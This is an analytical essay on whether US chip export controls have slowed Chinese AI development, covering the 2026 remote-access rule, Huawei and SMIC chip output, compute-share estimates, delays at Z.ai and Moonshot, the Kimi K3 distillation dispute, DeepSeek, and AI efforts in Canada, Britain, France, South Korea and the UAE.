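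The rule of 19 November 2026 is aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. A Chinese laboratory could previously use any number of Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without importing one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

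### Fewer and worse chips

The controls almost certainly kept some good chips out of China. In 2022 the Shanghai company Biren announced the BR100, which had a slightly higher theoretical speed than Nvidia's H100. Biren depended on TSMC to make the chip, and Blablová and Rahman report that restrictions on TSMC's production kept it off the market.

Huawei got around the same obstacle for a time. By one estimate, TSMC made more than two million chip components for companies that were secretly buying for Huawei. Huawei now relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Fewer than half of the chips SMIC made with one older process worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

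Memory limits Huawei even more. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

### China's total compute

The American share of the world's new AI computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

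It is hard to tell whether China's share fell because of the controls. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China 15%, but it counted known supercomputers rather than chip shipments. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such figures are lower bounds for China, because outsiders can verify only some of its systems. A Chinese engineer quoted in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) puts China's share at 21% and America's at 46%, but those figures cover computing capacity in general, so they are weak evidence about AI chips.

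Smuggling and renting add more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that a third of China's compute was smuggled, with the combined output of 660,000 H100 chips. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's compute would have been smuggled.

National shares based on where chips are located also leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a forecast, made before the November rule, that rented compute would rise from a million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If 660,000 was a third of the total, China had about two million of its own at the end of 2025, so renting would have added substantially to its compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the rented amount independently, but could only narrow it to between 670,000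 and nine million.

A single data centre is easier to check than a country. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted its cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much power its computers could use. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside.

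Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or 3 to 12% across the range. The paper projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The chips are spread over too many sites, and there are also too few of them in total. By March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the weaker 910B. At their published speeds, these equal roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 alone has.

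But Horinger exaggerates the disadvantage of Chinese laboratories, which also use Nvidia chips at home and abroad. If a 14-fold shortage applied to all their work, the earlier conversion from compute to time would imply a lag of nine to 14 months, longer than the four to eight months measured in 2026.

### Whether the controls caused the shortage

China's shortage of compute may have begun before the first broad export controls in October 2022. Epoch AI fitted trends to the training compute of 49 Chinese models and found that growth slowed from about October 2021. Another version of the analysis dated the slowdown to April 2021. The date is uncertain because the sample is small, but the 2022 rules can't have caused the whole slowdown. Earlier measures could have contributed, since Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

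Feith (2026) testified to the Senate that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly named access to advanced chips as a major constraint. The main rival explanation is a lack of capital, but Chinese companies still had money to buy chips. Shilov (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei postponed selling AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for Chinese customers.

But a shortage alone doesn't prove that the controls caused it. American cloud companies say they are short of compute too, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and no export control stops them from buying Nvidia's best chips. Even without the controls, some of China's demand would go unmet because Chinese companies would have to bid against much richer American ones.

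The easing of controls in January 2026 was too poor a test to settle this. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips, send the exports through testing in the United States and check who would use them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Chinese customs officials then blocked the first imports. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s in a year would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, but Nvidia had reportedly made only about 250,000 for China before it moved production capacity to newer chips.

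Three million H200s would have increased China's own compute about two and a half times from its level at the end of 2025. That would eventually have shortened its lag by about three to five months, if the leading laboratories had received a proportional share of the extra chips.

### The measured gap in models

Chinese models' lag behind US models has not clearly grown since 2022. It was longest for GPT-4, the first frontier model released under the controls, and has been shorter for later models.

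This comparison lacks a proper "before" period because Epoch AI's measurements of the gap start in 2023. The Chinese imitations of GPT-3 can't substitute for earlier measurements, because few laboratories were seriously trying to build such models then.

The controls would also take time to have an effect. A laboratory keeps using the chips it already has, and a new data centre at Horinger takes about two years to build and fill. Suppose China's stock of chips would have tripled every year without the controls, and the controls halved its purchases. After one year China would have two-thirds of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years about 56%. With effective compute growing 10- to 30-fold a year, this shortfall would add one and a half to two months to the lag after one year, and two to three months after two.

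An effect that small would be very hard to tell apart from errors in the test scores. A flat trend is therefore good evidence against a large effect, such as an extra year of lag, but not against a lag of a few extra months.

Better access to American models could also have hidden the effect of the controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours controls, thinks China is staying six to eight months behind the United States by relying more on American technology. He mentions distillation and the use of American chips abroad, although how much Moonshot used such chips to train K3 is disputed. If he is right, the controls have had an effect, but Chinese laboratories have so far offset it.

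### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The most direct evidence that restrictions are delaying Chinese models is a Reuters report of 26 November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date and then hoped to finish by the end of the year. A person familiar with the matter said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

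Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then not appear until mid-2027, according to KIberblick.

If the time between Moonshot's releases doubled from six months to 12, its average lag would grow by three months, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as K3 did. The lag grows between releases, so on average it exceeds the release-day lag by half the time between releases. China's overall lag would grow by less, because another company could set a new national record in the meantime.

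The new rule can't explain why Z.ai missed its November date, because it took effect only that month and data centres with existing Chinese customers still had 90 days to apply for licences. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at American companies. Moonshot reportedly switched to distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Losing access to either American models or American chips could delay a release, and the two losses happened within weeks of each other.

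Reuters did not name any of its sources on the delays, and Z.ai did not respond to its questions. People at a company with a late model might rather blame Washington than a failed training run. Moonshot's estimate is also for a complete loss of overseas compute, which may not happen if some data centres get licences or ignore the rule.

Z.ai may already be adapting. Three days before the Reuters report, it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets this model match others with two to three trillion parameters.

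### Whether controls backfire

Critics argue that export controls push China to develop technology that will end its dependence on foreign chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the restrictions to the spread of Chinese models that need less compute, and notes that developers have begun using Chinese chips to train models as well as to run them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

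But American laboratories can adopt any efficient methods that Chinese companies publish, and have more chips to use them on.

The argument is stronger for chips, because a domestic industry would keep its gains. But the timing doesn't fit well, because Chinese chips closed most of the speed gap before the controls, when their designers could still use TSMC. According to Blablová and Rahman, the best Western chip in 2018 was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one. By 2022 the H100 was 2.6 times as fast as Huawei's 910B, and in 2025 the B200 was three times as fast as the 910C.

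Huawei has greatly raised its production since then, and losing Nvidia as a competitor must have helped it find customers. In 2025 a Huawei executive said Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A year later the company had too few chips to export. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

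This makes a backlash before 2028 unlikely but is weaker evidence about the 2030s. If the controls eventually lead China to build a full supply chain that it would not otherwise have built, they could lengthen the American lead for several years and then shorten it. Beijing had already named AI hardware as a weakness in its 2017 plan, so it would probably have supported the industry without the controls, though perhaps with less urgency and fewer willing customers.

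### Effects on companies

Economists have better data on companies than on countries' leads in AI. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. The suppliers also became less profitable, employed fewer people and showed little sign of replacing the lost customers with new ones elsewhere. If lower profits lead to less research, export controls could slow the United States as well as China.

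Nvidia seems to have been an exception because it had other buyers. In the quarter that ended in July 2025 it sold no H20s in China, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Its revenue from data-centre computing was still $33.8 billion, 1% less than in the previous quarter and 50% more than a year before. Sales of other products must have risen by about $3.7 billion, nearly enough to make up the loss.

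As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the controls mostly change who gets the chips. The Institute for Progress argues that each time an H200 is exported to China, the United States loses more computing power than China gains, because the same factories could have made a more powerful chip for an American customer. That argument would fail if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had spare capacity.

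The evidence on Chinese companies' research is more mixed. In *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (2024), Han, Jiang and Mei used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated in each field. Greater separation was associated with more patents in China but lower productivity and market values for Chinese firms. This fits the idea that companies respond by inventing substitutes that work less well. But the finding is a correlation, and the data predate the 2022 controls. More patents also would not necessarily lead to better AI models.

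### What would have happened without the controls

People who disagree about whether the controls have worked often judge them against different goals. American Compass, a conservative think tank, says the strategy is working because its aim was the largest possible lead in total computing power. The case that the controls have succeeded by that measure is fairly good. Someone who expected them to stop China from building near-frontier models would call them a failure, since Chinese laboratories have built several.

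Neither result shows how many months the controls added to the lead. That depends on what Chinese laboratories would have built with free access to Nvidia's chips, and how many they would have bought depends on their capital, Nvidia's limited supply and Beijing's wish to favour Huawei. If they would have had twice as much compute, the controls have added about three months. If they would have had a fifth more, the controls have added less than one month.

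The November 2026 rule offers a better test than the earlier rules because it should affect Chinese laboratories unequally. A laboratory that rents most of its compute abroad could lose much of it, while one with its own chips in China would lose little. If both groups had been improving at similar rates before the rule and the heavy renters fell behind during 2027, the loss of compute would be the likely reason.

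Distillation could still distort the comparison. Moonshot appears to depend on both overseas chips and American models, so its results alone couldn't separate their effects. Researchers would need to find laboratories that lost access to one but not the other, and to know how much compute those laboratories had before the rule, which few companies publish.

Rental prices may give an earlier sign. The Business Times reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 within weeks, while Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. A lasting fall would suggest that the rule is keeping Chinese customers away, though prices also change for other reasons.

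Models released in early 2027 will provide little evidence of the rule's effect, because laboratories will have trained most of them on compute they rented before it took effect. By late 2027 Moonshot should have released K4 even on its pessimistic schedule. If the national lag is then a year or more, and the laboratories that lost the most compute have slowed the most, the case for controls will be much stronger. A lag still at four to eight months would count against controls only if the rule had reduced the compute available to Chinese laboratories. It might not, because the government could grant many licences or change the rule after public comments close on 19 January.

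## Case studies of companies and countries

Chips, talent, private money and state support usually occur together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one by comparing the United States with China. Some companies and smaller countries have had only one or two of these advantages, so their results are more informative.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek had private money and good researchers. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with profits from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which used machine learning to trade shares. More than half of the researchers on its papers whose careers are known had never worked or studied outside China. High-Flyer had already assembled about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, so DeepSeek had few chips by American standards but many for a Chinese start-up.

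DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export controls. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 chips it used.

DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, mostly by reinforcement learning. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without worked solutions, using only attempts at problems whose answers a computer could check. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71% during this training. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added some worked examples, partly to make the reasoning readable, and the score reached 80%, about the same as that of OpenAI's o1.

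The famous $6 million cost of DeepSeek's V3 comes from multiplying the chip-hours used to train it by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. DeepSeek later said the extra training for R1 cost $294,000. Neither figure includes salaries or experiments. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs used between 10% and 23% of research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $60 million at the same rent. That is still very little for a model like R1, which came out four months after the first preview of OpenAI's o1.

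DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a company can get close to the frontier without American-trained staff or a state investor. It is weaker evidence that chips don't matter, because the company depended on Nvidia chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, run into repeated failures and gone back to Nvidia's. The US government estimated that by April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. By then the company also faced stronger competition at home, including from Moonshot.

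### Moonshot and the dispute over Kimi K3

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023, and its early money came mostly from private investors, including Alibaba. It first became known for a chatbot that could read very long documents. It released Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, in July 2025 and K3, with nearly three times as many, a year later.

Six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building it with stolen technology. He wrote that officials had information that Moonshot had used distillation to copy from Anthropic's Fable while developing K3, as Chiacu reported for Reuters. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*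 that the Commerce Department was formally investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips.

In April, the White House had accused China in general terms of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. In July, it avoided condemning the method itself. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that "legitimate" distillation plays a vital role in open innovation.

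Several AI experts called the accusations against Moonshot political or reckless. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports the objections that US officials had not published evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The second objection concerns whether distillation is theft, not how much it helped K3.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, raised a third objection. Xian wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Those dates seem to be wrong, since scaling01 puts Fable 5's launch 37 days before K3's. Even 37 days is too short to train such a large model from scratch, but a company can train a nearly finished model on another model's answers in far less time. Xian's argument therefore counts against Moonshot having built K3 mainly from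 Fable, but not against it having made some use of Fable near the end of training.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its writing resembles Fable's. Both facts are consistent with distillation, but they don't show when it happened or on what scale. K3 could have learned the name from older Claude answers, some of which are publicly available on the web.

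Moonshot's own technical work probably explains a good part of K3's progress. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that new designs and better training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient in its use of compute as K2. genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, describes the main changes:

- Three-quarters of the attention layers use a cheaper method. Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. The cheaper method keeps a running summary of fixed size, and doubling the text only doubles the work.
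- Later layers can draw directly on the output of much earlier ones. In most models, each layer sees only what the previous layer passes on.
- The model contains 896 small expert networks and sends each token to only 16 of them. Moonshot found a better way to keep some experts from being overloaded while others sit idle.

Some of these methods build on DeepSeek's published research. Moonshot also used distillation openly, but with its own models. It trained nine specialised teacher models and combined their skills in K3. Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work speeding up the low-level code that runs on its chips.

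Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in a year is within the two- to sixfold range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for methods in general. Its methods seem to have improved about as fast as everyone else's, which would keep it from falling behind but wouldn't by itself close the gap. If effective compute at the frontier grows 10- to 30-fold a year, the gain equals three to five months of that growth.

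It is unclear whether Moonshot needed the chips in Thailand. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek's V3. Training K3 on as much text as V3 would have taken about 7.9 million H800-hours, or 3,600 H800s for three months. Moonshot probably used much more text. It ran some of K3's tests on H20s, the slower chips that China could buy legally, and it would need about 24,000 of those to match 3,600 H800s. A large Chinese company could have that many, but a start-up might find it easier to use better chips abroad.

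Whether that was illegal depends partly on whether Moonshot owned or rented the servers, because export controls at the time applied mainly to chip sales, and Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena ranking site, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese models advance only by learning from American ones. The published designs support his view, but K3's first place in Arena's web-page test is weaker evidence, because distillation can help a model do well on that test. On the public evidence, Moonshot made real improvements of its own but also had an unknown amount of help from American models and chips, so K3 doesn't show what a Chinese laboratory could do without that help.

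### Huawei and SMIC

The Chinese state has put far more effort into chips than into any single AI laboratory. Its main national chip fund has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in three rounds since 2014. SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, has state shareholders and has received a lot of government support. The armed forces once sponsored the industry directly. According to ISDP's *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion*, they now help steer a "national team" of largely civilian firms.

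Huawei's 910C, its best-selling chip as of March 2026, has a nominal speed of about 750 trillion operations a second. That places it between two Nvidia chips, the A100 from 2020 (312 trillion) and the H100 from 2022 (989 trillion). The 910C was therefore between two and four years behind when it was released in 2024, a lag several times that of Chinese AI models. In DeepSeek's tests, it delivered about 60% of the H100's performance, according to Blablová and Rahman.

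Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them, which in theory equal about 128 of Nvidia's B200s. But the links are less than half as fast as Nvidia's, and the system needs a lot of electricity, though China has plenty. Huawei's bigger problem is how few chips it can make. The historian Chris Miller told NeoFeed that TSMC would make 30 times as many AI chips in 2026 as the whole Chinese industry. This roughly agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

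Chinese chips can train good models. In January 2024 the software company iFlytek reported the first language model trained entirely on them. In May 2025 Huawei described Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 of its own chips, which it considered comparable to DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier. But Blablová and Rahman found that developers had used Western hardware for more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese-made language models released between 2017 and 2024. Tencent and ByteDance planned to use Huawei's chips to run models and save their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei has had to send engineers to customers such as Baidu to help them move their software to its chips.

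State support has helped China build a chip industry that can partly replace Nvidia but not match it. The effect of state support alone is harder to judge, because Huawei and SMIC had to work without the best foreign machines. South Korea and Taiwan also built their chip industries with state help, but they could buy whatever equipment they needed.

### Five other countries

Canada and Britain had strong AI research long before any country could lead in language models. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Alberta did much of the work behind modern AI. But Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and his former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in the United States. In 2017 Canada adopted the first national AI strategy and committed C$125 million, mostly for research and training. Its main developer of language models, Cohere, has concentrated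 on models that businesses can run on a few chips.

Google also bought Britain's best-known laboratory, DeepMind, in 2014. Much of the work on Gemini takes place in London, so Britain has frontier researchers and part of a frontier laboratory, but an American company owns the models and most of the chips. Britain attracted $4.5 billion in private AI investment in 2024, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $109.1 billion in the United States. Britain's public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, but many research groups share them.

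In France, three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The total is about half of what Anthropic spent on research and training compute that year. Mistral trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 Nvidia H200s and released it in December 2025, a year after DeepSeek's V3, which is almost the same size and has a similar design. According to an opinion article in Fair Observer, infrastructure gaps and data localisation rules are holding Mistral back.

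South Korea's government chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models and promised them chips, data and money, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million). It asked the teams to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews. At the first review, in January 2026, it dropped two teams, including the internet company Naver, which had used part of a Chinese Qwen model. This support depends on results, unlike most of the Chinese subsidies that economists have studied.

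The United Arab Emirates relied on state money and foreign researchers. In September 2023, a state institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then the largest open-weight language model. Training it took about four times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2, released two months earlier, but it scored only slightly higher on a common set of tests. In 2025 the country's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on a Qwen model from China, and later trained its own base model. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, which helps finance the American lead.

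The table shows roughly how far models trailed the frontier at the start of 2026. Cohere, LG and the Emirati university all compared their models favourably with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though the Emirati comparison was mostly about mathematics. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored within about a point of o1, which was released in December 2024. Mistral compared Large 3 with Kimi K2, a Chinese model that was then five months old. Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average.

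| Country | Main advantage | Model | Distance in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Research, talent | Cohere's Command A Reasoning | About a year |
| Britain | Research, talent | No British-owned model near the frontier | Not measured |
| France | Talent, private capital | Mistral Large 3 | About a year |
| South Korea | State programme, large companies | LG's K-EXAONE | About a year |
| United Arab Emirates | State capital, foreign researchers | K2 Think | At least a year |

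These distances are probably too short, because the developers chose the tests.

Regulation doesn't explain much of the pattern. Britain relies on existing regulators, France is subject to the European Union's AI Act, and South Korea has its own comprehensive AI law, but none of the three has a national developer at the frontier.

### Sorting countries by yes-or-no conditions

*Pathways to Technological Hegemony*, a paper by the Brazilian researchers Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, concludes that government investment and military integration matter most for leadership in AI. The researchers scored the United States and China yes or no on five conditions: regulation, government investment, a dynamic private sector, military integration and dependence on foreign chips. They found that a dynamic private sector was neither essential nor decisive by itself. Inkstick's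 *Deep Dive* summarises the paper.

Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, treats each country as a combination of conditions. A condition is necessary if every country with the outcome has it, and sufficient if every country with the condition has the outcome. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and two countries can fill at most two of them.

With so few cases, a condition can easily look necessary by luck. Suppose all five conditions were irrelevant and each had an even chance of being present in either country. Each would have a one-in-four chance of being present in both, and the chance that at least one would look necessary is:

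1 − (3/4)⁵ = 76%

Sufficiency is impossible to test, because the study has no country that failed to reach the frontier.

The finding about private companies probably depends on a single score. If both countries had scored yes, the method would have classed a dynamic private sector as "necessary", like the other two conditions, so one of them, presumably China, must have scored no. A no for China is hard to defend for frontier models, because private companies built R1 and K3 and Chinese developers have competed intensely with each other.

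The role of the armed forces in sustaining a lead in AI also looks doubtful. The paper treats the Pentagon's Project Maven as central to American dominance, but Google decided in 2018 not to renew its work on the project. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024, ten months after it released GPT-4. Military money supported earlier research on AI and chips, but it contributed more slowly and less directly. Russia would be a useful third case because its government has invested in AI and its army uses it, yet no Russian model is near the frontier.

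The score for chips measures dependence on foreign manufacturers rather than access to chips. The United States counts as dependent because TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, while China counts as less dependent because it supports its own manufacturers. But American laboratories can buy TSMC's best chips and Chinese ones can't do so freely, so a condition based on access would reverse the scores. The study also can't explain why one country is several months ahead, because it counts both as having reached the frontier.

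### National AI indices

National indices combine many measures in one score. Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, gave the United States 68.1 points and China 59.4. They measured each indicator against fixed high and low values and chose the weights partly by expert judgement. The points below already include the weights:

| Dimension | Weight | United States | China | American lead |
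|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 | −2.9 |

Policy and governance contributes more to the American lead than technical performance does, despite its smaller weight. The American score for policy is also a matter of opinion, since the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. If social impact counted for 31% and the other weights shrank in proportion, the United States and China would tie, and with any higher weight China would lead.

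Size also affects the scores. Li and Yin scored seven Chinese regions as well, and the highest, around Shanghai, got 40.0, far below the national score. The national score therefore can't be an average of the regional scores. It probably depends on totals, such as the number of patents or robots, which would put small countries at a disadvantage however good their laboratories were.

Indices can show where a country is strong or weak, as in China's lead in social impact here. They can't show what causes a lead, because their weights are chosen rather than estimated. BCG (2026) compares countries on 19 variables that it judged most critical for developing AI, so its results depend on that judgment. Prabhakar and colleagues avoid some of this problem by excluding compute and talent from their policy score and by not ranking countries on workforce figures that use different definitions.

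### Which drivers are not enough alone

Canada and Britain had early research and talent but did not gain a national lead, because American companies could hire their researchers and buy their start-ups. The United Arab Emirates used state capital to build a very large model in 2023, but it was not very good. South Korea's programme quickly produced competent models, though they were about a year behind the leading ones. Despite decades of state support, China remains years behind Nvidia in chips, partly because of export controls.

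Compute has also not been enough to secure a lead. Falcon 180B used four times as much compute as Llama 2 but scored almost the same, and Google trailed OpenAI and Anthropic for months while probably having more chips than either. Access to open research was not enough for Mistral, which could read DeepSeek's papers and inspect its models. The amount of private capital Mistral raised was not enough either, though the larger amounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have might be.

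These failures don't show that any of the drivers is unimportant, because most of the countries lacked several at once, and a small country may have had too little of its main advantage. DeepSeek and Moonshot came closer to the frontier with a combination of skilled researchers, private money, Nvidia chips and methods that others had published.
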